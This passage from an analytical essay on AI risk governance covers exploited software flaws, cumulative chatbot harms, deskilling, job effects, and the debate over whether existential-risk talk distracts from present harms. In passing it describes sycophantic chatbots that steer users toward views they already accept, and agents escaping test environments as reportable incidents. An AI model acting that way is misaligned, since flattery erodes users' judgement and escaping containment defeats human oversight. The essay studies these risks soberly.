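| Exploited flaws, Google | 127 | 141 by the end of August | Up 11%, or 67% per month |

The number of exploited flaws rose substantially on every list, though more slowly than the number of recorded flaws. The share of recorded flaws that were exploited was stable at 1.4% during 2026, down from about 1.8% in 2025, when VulnCheck counted 884 exploited flaws. If the share had stayed at the 2025 level, attackers would have exploited nearly 1,800 flaws by mid-November 2026.

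Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, warns against dividing one count by the other. More organisations can now issue identification numbers, which raises the number of recorded flaws without changing what attackers do. The absolute counts are therefore the better guide, but they have problems too.

VulnCheck's total is hard to reconcile with its earlier figures. Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, only 10% more than in the previous six months. To reach 1,363, VulnCheck would have had to add 868 in four and a half months, more than double the earlier monthly rate. Attackers may have sped up in the autumn, or the two totals may count different things. The other lists at least show the same trend.

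All three lists count distinct flaws rather than attacks or victims, so a flaw that criminals use against 10,000 companies counts the same as one they use once. Better detection can also raise the counts even when crime has not increased. Garrity links much of a rise that began in 2024 to security firms that started numbering flaws in WordPress plugins on a large scale.

AI's contribution to the attacks is less clear than its contribution to finding flaws. Garrity examined 1,061 flaws found with AI and found that attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%), about the same share as for other flaws. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare software before and after a patch, which reveals the flaw the patch fixes. In one case, an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and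 five more groups had started within seven days.

### Whether repairs are keeping up

AI is finding software flaws much faster than fixes are being recorded. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Since September, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

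The ledger isn't a good measure of repairs, so this may not mean that the system is losing its capacity to recover. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft find in their own products and quietly patch. At least 1,654 of the findings are duplicates. Garrity also complained after the first half of the year that Anthropic had not updated the ledger since its launch, so outsiders can't tell from it whether repairs have stalled or just haven't been recorded.

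VulnCheck's timing data are similarly ambiguous. The median time between the publication of a flaw and evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. This suggests that defenders have less time, but the median can also fall in a year with many more new flaws, because attackers have more new flaws to choose from, even if nobody attacks any particular flaw sooner. The number of flaws that attackers used within 31 days of publication was about 200, in line with the two previous years.

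Defenders have clearly adapted:

- Since October the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, have handled less serious reports in public so that more people can help to assess and fix them.
- CISA now tells federal agencies to set deadlines by risk, with three days for the most dangerous flaws. (KIberblick also cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that, when somebody publishes working attack code, 88% of attacks begin within 48 hours, so three days may still be too slow.)
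- GitHub and Microsoft ran a pilot that cut thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects, according to Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*.

Large companies also seem able to cope with the volume. According to Hinton, Microsoft published about 100 flaws a month before June, 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Attackers had used only three of the September flaws and one of the October ones. Researchers at Cisco Talos, a security group, expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code and developers use it to check new code before release. They point to a type of flaw first recognised in 2000, which researchers found more and more often until 2005 and less often after that. If they are right, the backlog is a one-time problem and the resulting software will be safer.

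Harm can spread through shared software. Cisco Talos' *The Q1 vulnerability pulse* (2026) describes several compromises early in the year, involving tools such as Trivy, LiteLLM and axios that many developers build into their own work. Garrity reports a smaller case on decoy computers run by VulnCheck. Attackers broke in through LangFlow, a tool for building AI agents. They stole login details, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude, and tried to move on to other machines.

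Neither example shows that the large number of flaws found with AI caused harm to spread. Google describes an attacker who planned to make wide use of an exploit that Google believes was developed with AI. Google found the exploit first, which may have prevented the attack.

### Harm without an incident report

Unlike software flaws, many other harms from AI are neither numbered nor dated, and Li and colleagues argue that safety work therefore underestimates them. They call this "trajectory neglect", which happens when people concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents and overlook harms that depend on a whole history of use.

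In their example, somebody keeps asking a chatbot whether an argument with a friend proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, so a reviewer who checked any one of them would approve it. But over several months the chatbot learns which explanations the person accepts and offers more of them, and the person finds other explanations harder to consider.

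Li and colleagues give three reasons why cumulative harm from AI is hard to see, two of which are salience and attribution. A gradual loss of independent judgement leaves nothing as clear to inspect as a dangerous answer, which can be copied and shown to a committee. It is also hard to tell whether a chatbot caused a user's isolation, because the person may have been withdrawing already.

The remaining reason is that harm is hard to measure. Researchers have to decide which outcome matters, over what period to measure it and what to compare it with. Averages can also hide harm to a minority. Suppose 900 of a chatbot's 1,000 users gain one point on a scale of well-being and the other 100 lose nine points each. The average change is zero, although a tenth of the users are much worse off.

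Li and colleagues' position paper argues for a research priority and doesn't report new data. They treat social media as a source of hypotheses. For example, one study found that people expressed more moral outrage after their earlier posts expressing it won approval. Chatbots might produce stronger feedback, because they can reply to the user's latest objection and may remember it a month later, but Li and colleagues say nobody has demonstrated this. They also don't claim that accumulated harms matter more than existential threats.

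The difficulty of measuring a harm is not evidence for or against its existence. Even when a harm is visible, it can be hard to tell whether it is accumulating. Software flaws are among the most visible harms, yet it is still unclear whether the people who repair them are falling behind.

### Skills, judgement and trust

The best evidence of weakened capacity comes from medicine. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by about 6% three months after they began working with it. If the AI became unavailable, patients would be worse off than if the hospital had never bought it. However, other changes over the same months might explain part of this before-and-after difference, and one measurement isn't enough to establish whether the decline continued.

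Other studies are consistent with this concern but do not measure a decline. In a survey of 666 people, heavier users of AI rated their own critical thinking lower, but people who find such thinking difficult may use AI more. An experiment with 2,784 participants avoided this problem through random assignment, and found that participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort. This shows how errors can go uncorrected, but not whether people get worse at catching them over time.

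Longer experiments on chatbots have had mixed results. Li and colleagues cite a study in which three weeks of talking to a sycophantic AI, one that agrees too readily, affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with ordinary social contact. They also cite a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, who randomly assigned people to different types of chatbot conversation and found no significant effect on the outcomes they measured. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but their problems may have come first. Another study found that AI companions briefly reduced loneliness.

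None of these studies measured public trust in information, which Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040 depends on. The closest finding is that people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their opinions towards the ones it suggested. If millions of people write with the same few models, their opinions might shift in the same direction. That is an inference from a laboratory result, and even if it is correct, people would not necessarily trust each other or their government less.

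Possible defences include requiring people to think slowly before they accept a suggestion, and "reliance drills" that test whether employees rely too heavily on AI. Bengio and colleagues warn that the usefulness of these defences varies a great deal with the task and the user. People also delegate work to AI because it is convenient, so they may resist having to work without it.

### Jobs

*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) cites a study of an online freelance market. After ChatGPT's release, weekly job posts in writing and programming fell by 21% compared with posts for work that depends more on manual skills. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image-generating AI appeared. The comparison with manual work helps rule out a general slump in hiring, which would have affected both kinds of work.

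Job posts can fall without employment falling, because a client who stops hiring freelance writers may give the work to an employee who uses AI, and a writer who loses one kind of work may find another. The figures also come from a 2024 study of early systems in one market, so they are a poor guide to employment in 2026. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* that economists still disagree about AI's effects on the labour market.

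Job losses would fit the accumulative pathway only if each wave made the next one harder to absorb. Hazra and colleagues suggest how this might happen. People normally save in good years and spend those savings in bad ones, but that is difficult if they can't predict their earnings. Workers in threatened occupations might then save more as a precaution, while people with low or falling wages couldn't. Those who saved more would be more resilient, although they would buy less from shops. Those who couldn't would have no savings left when the next shock arrived.

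This is a theory about households, and Hazra and colleagues don't test it. They recommend defences, including support for displaced workers and payment for people whose work companies use to train AI, but these recommendations aren't evidence that anybody has adapted.

### Many organisations, the same models

Direct evidence is thinnest for correlated failure, in which organisations that share a model all fail at once. Darius and colleagues looked for risks from interacting AI systems by building two scenarios. In the first, about an electricity grid, AI trading agents start to copy one another, which makes prices swing. In the second, about social welfare, several systems together end up scoring citizens, although nobody set out to build a scoring system. The scenarios are hypothetical, and Darius and colleagues describe research on such risks as only beginning.

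Researchers have observed that people who use the same AI produce similar work, which is one of the conditions for correlated failure. Hazra and colleagues cite studies finding that AI reduces the variety of language and content in writing and makes college application essays more alike. Similar mistakes could do far more damage than similar essays, which do little.

Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, about one good applicant in 1,000 is rejected by all three. If they all use the same model in the same way, 100 in 1,000 are. Each employer's error rate is 10% in both cases, so an auditor who inspected them separately would miss the difference but could detect it by sending the same 1,000 applications to all three.

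### Telling accumulation from harm that is absorbed

Recovery distinguishes a society that is absorbing harm from one that is wearing down, but it is harder to measure than growth or damage. For each area, the table lists what researchers have observed, what people infer from it, and a measure that would help settle the question.

| Area | Observed | Inferred | Useful measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
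| Software security | More exploited flaws, large backlogs, defenders adapting | AI-found flaws are overwhelming the people who repair them | Time taken to fix serious flaws |
| Skills and judgement | Lower unaided performance in one clinical study | Skills keep declining, and people can no longer oversee AI | Repeated tests without AI |
| Trust in information | Chatbots shift users' opinions in experiments | Public trust collapses | Surveys that follow the same people for years |
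| Jobs | Fewer posts for some freelance work | Each wave of losses is harder to absorb | Time until displaced workers earn as much as before |
| Shared models | More similar writing | Many organisations fail together | Overlap between their errors |

These measures are useful only if somebody repeats them. Suppose a hospital scores its doctors at 100 before they start using AI and at 94 three months later. If the later scores are 93, 93 and 94, the drop was a one-time loss, and the hospital can decide whether the tool is worth it. If they are 88, 82 and 76, the doctors are still losing skills they would need if the AI failed. A single before-and-after comparison can't distinguish these cases because it provides only the first two scores.

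Recovery times are also comparable only when the shocks are of similar size, as the benefits office's backlogs were. If maintainers take twice as long to clear 1,400 reports as they once took to clear 100, they are working seven times as fast.

Governments could organise such measures using a framework adapted by Simons and colleagues. It distinguishes vulnerability (the conditions that leave a society exposed), coping capacity (what helps it respond straight after a shock) and adaptive capacity (what reduces risk over the longer term). An earlier team designed the framework for countries and tried it on Australia. Simons and colleagues use it to assess how companies that deploy AI agents affect everybody else's resilience, with Microsoft's public documents as a test case. Such documents can show that a company offers customers a tool for monitoring its agents, but not whether customers who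 use it recover faster from failures. Somebody would have to record failures and repairs to find that out.

Hospitals and software projects could collect most of these data about themselves. For chatbots, the equivalent record is a person's private conversations over months or years. Li and colleagues suggest looking for signs such as repeated agreement without good reason, increasingly narrow advice, or a chatbot that keeps returning to a weakness it has inferred in the user. They also warn that searching for these patterns could become surveillance, so they call for consent, limited storage and collecting as little data as possible. Those limits are sensible, but they will leave some of the slowest harms among the hardest to measure.

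## Does attention to one kind of risk crowd out the other?

Retesting doctors every year, or surveying the same people for a decade, takes money and skilled staff that a government could use to test frontier models instead. The government has to choose between working on slow harms and working on sudden disasters only where the two compete, and they can compete in several ways.

Public concern is the easiest resource to share between the two kinds of risk, because a person can worry about both wrongly refused benefits and attacks on power grids. Political time is scarcer, because a committee that spends its autumn on a frontier-model bill can't also spend it on hiring software. Money moves between the two more easily than expertise does, since an auditor of benefits software may not know how to test whether a model can hack a grid. Even when there is time and money for both, rules can conflict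 if a measure against one danger makes the other worse.

### The distraction argument

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large risks from technology, published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, replied that the letter addressed none of the harm AI was already doing, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and be accountable for what their products do. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media.

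That June an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about an AI "doomsday". According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the editorial argued that such talk benefits technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening calls for regulation, and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues explain more fully how the crowding out would happen in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*. Governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. They would let some research on extinction continue but don't want it to be a global priority. They also think prioritising existential risk may hamper work on known harms, while "the converse is not true". That is hard to reconcile with their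 own explanation, because if committee time is scarce, time spent on bias also leaves less for bioweapons.

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated systems, makes a different objection. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously and accept that work on present and future dangers could in theory inform each other. But they think this fails under longtermism, which they define as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions.

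Suppose 10 trillion people could live in the future. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a billion would then save 10,000 lives on average, more than a programme certain to save 5,000 people this year. By this reasoning, even a tiny cut in extinction risk outweighs any present harm if the future population is large enough. Loi and colleagues also object that human dignity isn't a quantity that can be added up and outweighed.

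This claim is about what a method of reasoning implies, so no survey or budget could refute it. But it applies only to people who use that method. A regulator who counts only the 8 billion people alive today would value the same reduction at eight lives and choose the other programme.

Loi and colleagues also say that longtermism suits AI companies because it focuses on risks that don't threaten their business. That claim has become harder to believe since 2025, because nonprofits have cited catastrophic risk in asking a court to stop frontier development, and OpenAI has said it paused training its most capable models.

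### Checking the premises

Swoboda and colleagues' *Examining Popular Arguments* breaks the distraction argument into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: hype and investment grow, executives dominate policy debates while advocating self-regulation, companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and politicians write laws about future AI. The second is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from real harms today. For each effect, the paper considers whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

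| Claimed effect | Does it exist? | Does talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hype and investment | Yes: funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion | No evidence: ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily: money could go to both problems |
| Executives dominate | Partly: academics and civil society speak too | Probably not: executives already had power and money | It could |
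| Companies stress future risks | Limited evidence: Google publicly apologised for biased images | Doubtful: OpenAI allegedly stopped staff from warning regulators | Somewhat, if they play down current harms |
| Politicians stress future AI | Mostly not: California passed laws on deepfakes | No: its governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | In principle |

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that there could be some distraction. (One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute.)

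Some of their replies are weaker than others. A company could silence its staff about near-term risks while talking a great deal about long-term ones, so the allegation against OpenAI is weak evidence either way. California has since passed SB 53, so their main example of a politician resisting such laws is out of date.

A critic could also drop the claims about hype and executives and keep only Richards and colleagues' point about scarcity. Swoboda and colleagues answer, correctly, that attention and resources "are not always zero-sum", but this leaves open how often they are zero-sum.

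### The converse complaint

People who worry about catastrophe could also complain that work on bias and misinformation diverts effort from preventing it. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, expected such complaints from both sides but found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from people who work on present harms. This is an impression from his reading rather than a count, and his own work is mostly on catastrophic risk. Still, the example he gives from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is mild. Hinton thinks that being replaced by smarter machines is a more serious threat than discrimination, but adds that discrimination needs confronting urgently.

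The philosopher Huw Price comes closer to making the converse complaint. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk to the whole species. By that standard, *Nature* would have needed to be extraordinarily confident that the warnings were wrong to dismiss them as "fearmongering narratives".

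Price is right that serious risks should not be dismissed, but such a risk can still deserve only a small budget. Richards and colleagues give the example of asteroids, which could end civilisation but on which governments spend relatively little. How much to spend depends on what the money would achieve, as in the comparison of benefits per dollar. Price wants both kinds of risk covered, partly because present decisions about technology can constrain later ones.

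### What headlines did to people's concerns

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument on 10,800 people in three online experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

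Researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about existential risk from AI, another read about immediate harms, and a third read about benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers.

Participants then rated different outcomes of AI. The first study asked what AI was likely to cause or be capable of causing. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up an outcome's likelihood with its importance, so the second study asked about each separately. The third study used all the measures. The table gives the effects of the existential-risk headlines in points on each scale. An asterisk marks effects that stayed statistically significant after correcting for the large number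 of tests.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI can cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI can cause existential risks (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI can cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI can cause immediate harms (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

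The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. Even if none were true, about three would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance.

Most of the results contradict the distraction argument. Reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about it and, on most measures, left their concern about immediate harms unchanged or a little higher. Whatever they had read, participants also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

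The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study. Its p-value after correction was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so it isn't a clear null result. The third study didn't reproduce the fall, and a rough calculation from its published p-value suggests that the true effect there was between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. The second study included Britons and had each person rate one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while the third had Americans rate them all. Either difference might explain the gap between the results. On the University of Zurich's news site, Hoes describes the finding more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

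### From concern to budgets and laws

Ratings of concern can't show what happens to a budget, because a participant can give every risk a ten. Suppose a parliamentary committee holds 30 hearings a year on AI and divides them in proportion to its members' concern, which they rate at 6 for bias and 3 for catastrophe. Bias gets 20 hearings and catastrophe gets 10. If concern about catastrophe rises to 4, bias gets only 18 hearings, even though concern about bias hasn't fallen.

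The committee might also respond to the extra concern by holding more hearings. If it held 40, bias would get 24 and catastrophe 16. Bias would gain hearings as long as the total was at least 34. Häggström describes the two possibilities for any pair of neighbouring fields: a fixed pool, in which one field's gain is the other's loss, or a spillover, in which interest in one enlarges the pool for both.

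Reading headlines for a few minutes also differs from living through years of campaigning and news coverage. Legislators may not react like survey participants, because they respond to lobbyists, party leaders and scandals as well as to their own fears.

The early evidence weakly favours spillover. Häggström cites an analysis which found that attention and resources for work on present harms rose substantially during the rest of 2023, after warnings of extinction filled the news that spring. But ChatGPT had made everything about AI more prominent, so they might have risen even more without the warnings. Häggström also cites an experiment by Friedrich, in which people who had first read about catastrophic risk showed more support for tackling present harms.

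More recent evidence on legislation is mixed. The EU can already enforce its rules for frontier models but has postponed those for everyday high-risk uses, which looks like crowding out. The postponed rules still lacked technical standards, while experts had finished the Code of Practice for frontier models. If those experts would otherwise have written the missing standards, the frontier rules took expertise away from the everyday ones, but if they had different skills, the delay would probably have happened anyway. The amendment that postponed the rules also banned more harmful uses, so lawmakers hadn't lost interest in present harms.

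American states have managed to pass both kinds of law, and most of their AI laws are still about present harms.

The International AI Safety Report stopped covering bias and privacy in 2026, which is a clearer sign of displacement. Other bodies may cover them instead, but a minister who relies on this report alone will now read less about present harms.

Loi and colleagues point to $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. They also found that in August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI advertised fewer research jobs on AI's effects on society than on more speculative dangers. This evidence shows where resources went, but not where they would have gone otherwise. A donor who cares mostly about extinction might have spent the money on pandemics instead, in which case the grants took no money from work on algorithmic bias. Direct competition is more plausible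 within a company that has a fixed number of research posts.

The dispute between the two camps may also crowd out people who belong to neither. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither talk of utopia and dystopia nor a focus on immediate harms adequately describes what AI could do to poorer countries.

### Agreeing on policies but not on reasons

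People concerned about either kind of risk can support a measure that reduces both without first deciding which matters more. A 2018 article on the Future of Life Institute's website called people who care about current systems and people who care about future ones "natural allies". Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue more fully in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that people worried about the long term should care about today's policies and collaborations, because these could significantly affect later outcomes. They add that people worried about the present could use the other group's forecasting and contingency planning. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on current problems could also help prevent extinction.

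Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommend applying ordinary corporate risk management to AI. Competent managers at a chemical company work to prevent spills this year and also plan for a future in which the company's whole business model may fail. Sætra and Danaher would place each AI risk on a grid of likelihood and impact, then decide whether to tolerate it, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. This would at least make people state their estimates. A critic could accept that runaway AI belongs on the grid and still argue for tolerating the risk for now.

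Sætra and Danaher doubt that everyone would take part, and a grid won't help much if one side thinks the other is acting in bad faith. They quote the linguist Emily Bender, one of Gebru's co-authors, who says that people focused on existential risk are "not natural allies" of those concerned with present harms. She sees the first group as powerful latecomers who ignored years of work by AI's critics.

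Stix and Maas (2021) argue in *Bridging the Gap* that people concerned with near-term and long-term AI risks can cooperate on policy without resolving their disagreement. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without settling why. Countries with very different philosophies accepted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in this way. Stix and Maas recommend such agreements when a problem is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon. They suggest four areas: norms for publishing research, military AI, disinformation, and protection from systems that manipulate or monitor citizens.

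Stix and Maas support their argument with historical cases. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed missile defences agreed closely on concrete goals and helped to bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Stix and Maas think nanotechnology researchers missed a chance to shape policy when they quarrelled in public in 2003. These cases are hand-picked, and the scientists in the first had the advantage of knowing exactly which weapon they opposed.

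Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement can break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits, and that it can end a debate that might have led both sides to a better policy. The worst result would be agreement on something as vague as "responsible AI", which commits nobody to anything and hides the dispute.

### Reporting, audits and liability

The two camps could share an incident reporting office that receives reports of wrongly refused benefits and of agents that escape from test environments. But they would have to agree on what counts as an incident, and existing laws differ on this. California's definition would not cover the refusals and probably not the Medicare breach. A law could have two triggers, one for serious harm to a person and one for loss of control even if nobody is hurt. It would also need separate staff for each. If the office received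 10,000 complaints about refusals and five reports of escapes in a year, people working through a single queue might reach the escapes months late.

Audits for near-term and long-term risks both need independent auditors with access to a company's systems and protection from retaliation, and one law could provide all of this. But checking whether hiring software treats older applicants fairly takes different skills from testing whether a model will help to attack a power grid. People focused on either kind of risk can share the legal powers, but they would still compete for the budget that pays the auditors.

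Liability suits ordinary harms best. Sætra and Danaher note that it compensates victims and deters risky behaviour. But a company can't pay more than it has. A developer worth $50 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can lose only a twentieth of that amount, so it has too little reason to prevent the disaster. Compulsory insurance would help up to the amount that insurers could pay. To prevent larger harms, a government has to restrict the activity beforehand, and members of a coalition formed to support compensation may disagree about restrictions.

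### Open release

The camps' interests diverge more sharply over whether developers should publish the weights of powerful models. Richards and colleagues accept that limits on open release make sense if the aim is to prevent an AI beyond human control, but they warn that the same limits could hinder transparency and efforts to prevent monopolies. For somebody worried about bioweapons, open release is itself the danger, because nobody can take back published weights.

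Stix and Maas expect agreement on norms for publishing research, among other areas. Both camps might well agree that researchers should consider misuse before they publish, but that commitment wouldn't tell a developer what to do with a finished model. It is close to the kind of vague agreement Stix and Maas warn about.

Under a more specific compromise, developers could disclose their training data and let outside researchers study a model under supervision, without publishing its weights. This would meet much of what Gebru and colleagues asked for. But it wouldn't help a small company that wants to run a powerful model without depending on a large one, so the worry about monopoly would remain.

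The two sides could also agree to allow open release up to some level of dangerous capability, but they would have to choose that level. Suppose publishing a model would let hundreds of small companies compete with the largest ones, but would also add a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, or 100 deaths a year on average. Someone who trusts that estimate might accept the risk for the sake of competition, while someone who thinks the true chance is 1 in 100 would expect 10,000 deaths a year and refuse. They can't settle this while leaving their reasons aside, because they disagree about how dangerous the model is.

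## Do accumulating harms deserve priority?

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still share an incident office or an audit law, but somebody has to decide how much money each danger gets. One view is that harms that build up should come first, because they hurt people now and could also end in collapse. The part of the argument about collapse has four premises:

1. Small harms from AI raise the chance of systemic collapse.
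2. Governance can reduce those harms.
3. Reducing them lowers the chance of collapse more, per unit of effort, than the alternatives would.
4. Delay is costly.

The first two premises don't justify giving accumulating harms priority without the comparison in the third. Suppose that small harms do raise the chance of collapse, and that $100 million of software audits would cut that chance from 13.5% to 13%. If $100 million of spare transformers would cut it to 10%, a government should buy the transformers first.

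Hazra and colleagues argue that AI safety should prioritise the future of work, and suggest that the greatest immediate risk may be the loss of people's agency and "economic dignity" as workers. They think researchers have concentrated too narrowly on harmful content, manipulation, hacking and bioweapons. They may be right about both the size of the problem and its neglect, but a government would still need to know whether a million dollars of help for displaced workers would prevent more harm than a million dollars of protection against bioweapons. Neglect is some evidence that it would, since the first projects in a neglected field are often the best ones, but people also neglect problems they have no idea how to solve.

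The premise about delay has some support. Simons and colleagues cite an old claim from the study of technology that people are freest to choose how to use a technology when they first introduce it. Once every benefits office in a country has built its procedures around one supplier's software, for example, switching is expensive. The resilience model, which scores a society from 0 to 100, gives a similar result. Ten periods of raised harm lowered resilience from 80 to 54. If the government then returned harm to its old level, resilience would take another 16 periods to recover to 75.

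Delay can do just as much harm with other risks, though. If a government waits a year to regulate open release, somebody may publish a dangerous model in the meantime, and nobody can take it back. Urgency is a reason to prioritise accumulating harms only if they become harder to fix at a faster rate than other dangers do.

### For the victims' sake

The woman whom the city wrongly refused housing benefit has a claim because she was eligible. Even if wrong refusals had no effect on society's resilience, the city should still fix its software and pay her. Her advocates would take a risk by resting her case on a theory of collapse, because anyone who rejected the theory would then seem to have a reason to reject her claim too.

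The two reasons for acting also apply to different harms. A program that only one city uses might wrongly refuse 500 families, which would be terrible for them but barely affect the country's ability to survive a blackout. If doctors gradually lose the ability to spot tumours without AI, the loss may harm nobody until the AI fails, so no patient complains, but it could matter a great deal in a crisis. A government that went by complaints would fix the refusals and miss the doctors' loss of skill, while one that cared only about collapse might do the opposite.

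A city could reasonably treat fair decisions as a duty that it pays for in any case, and compare only its other measures by how much each lowers the chance of a disaster.

### Three ways to buy the same reduction

In the resilience model, each period brings harm h, which lowers resilience, and society restores a share r of the resilience it has lost. Resilience settles at R = 100 − h/r. Suppose one shock arrives in each period and causes a collapse if it is larger than resilience, which happens with probability e^(−R/20). With h at 6 and r at 0.10, resilience settles at 40 and the chance of collapse is 13.5% per period.

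A government could lower that chance to about 8.2% in three ways. The costs in the table are invented.

| Measure | Example | Resilience | Chance of collapse | Cost | Fall in percentage points per $100 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut h from 6 to 5 | Audits that prevent a sixth of the harm | 50 | 8.2% | $500 million | 1.1 |
| Raise r from 0.10 to 0.12 | Quicker appeals, emergency payments, repair crews | 50 | 8.2% | $200 million | 2.7 |
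| Make shocks 39% rarer | Safeguards on models that could attack power grids | 40 | 8.2% | $300 million | 1.8 |

At these prices, faster recovery comes first and preventing small harms comes last. If the audits cost $150 million instead, they would come first, at 3.6 points per $100 million. The model can't be used to rank the three without cost estimates.

The ranking also changes as the government spends. Once it has paid for faster recovery, the audits would lower the chance of collapse from 8.2% to 5.4%, about half as many percentage points as before that spending, while safeguards against shocks would lower it to 5.0%. At the costs in the table, the next $300 million should go to the safeguards.

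Fragility makes all three measures more valuable. In a healthier society, with h at 2, resilience is 80 and the chance of collapse is 1.8%. Making shocks 39% rarer lowers that chance by only 0.7 percentage points, compared with 5.3 in the fragile society. Cutting h by one point also lowers it by 0.7, and raising r to 0.12 lowers it by only 0.3, because there is less lost resilience to restore. So evidence that AI has made society fragile, which people use to argue for giving small harms priority, is also a good reason to spend more on preventing power cuts and pandemics.

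### What 272 experts expected by 2030

Nobody has measured h or r for a real society, let alone what it would take to change them. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts how likely catastrophe was with and without extra efforts to prevent it, and the answers are a rough substitute for those measurements.

The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts from 37 countries completed all three. They considered 24 risks, ranging from discrimination, fraud and job losses to weapons and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings.

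For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once for business as usual, with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for a world in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

The catastrophic level covered deaths and financial losses as well as outcomes such as a global loss of privacy or a permanent authoritarian regime. MIT FutureTech, a research group that helped run the study, says experts had to rate each risk by the most severe type of harm it could cause.

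Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. These figures can't be added up. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but if a single chain of events caused all of them, it would be 10%. The experts gave every risk a lower chance with the extra mitigation efforts, but still at least 5%. The table gives the results for seven of the risks. Its figures for environmental harm under business as usual and for false information after mitigation come from PPC Land, a trade news site.

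| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigation | Share of the risk removed, roughly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Races between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 60% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 17% | 9% | 45% |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% | 45% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 45% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 45% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 40% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 30% |

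"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" is broader and also includes harm that a capable system causes by accident or for its own ends.

### Reading the difference as governability

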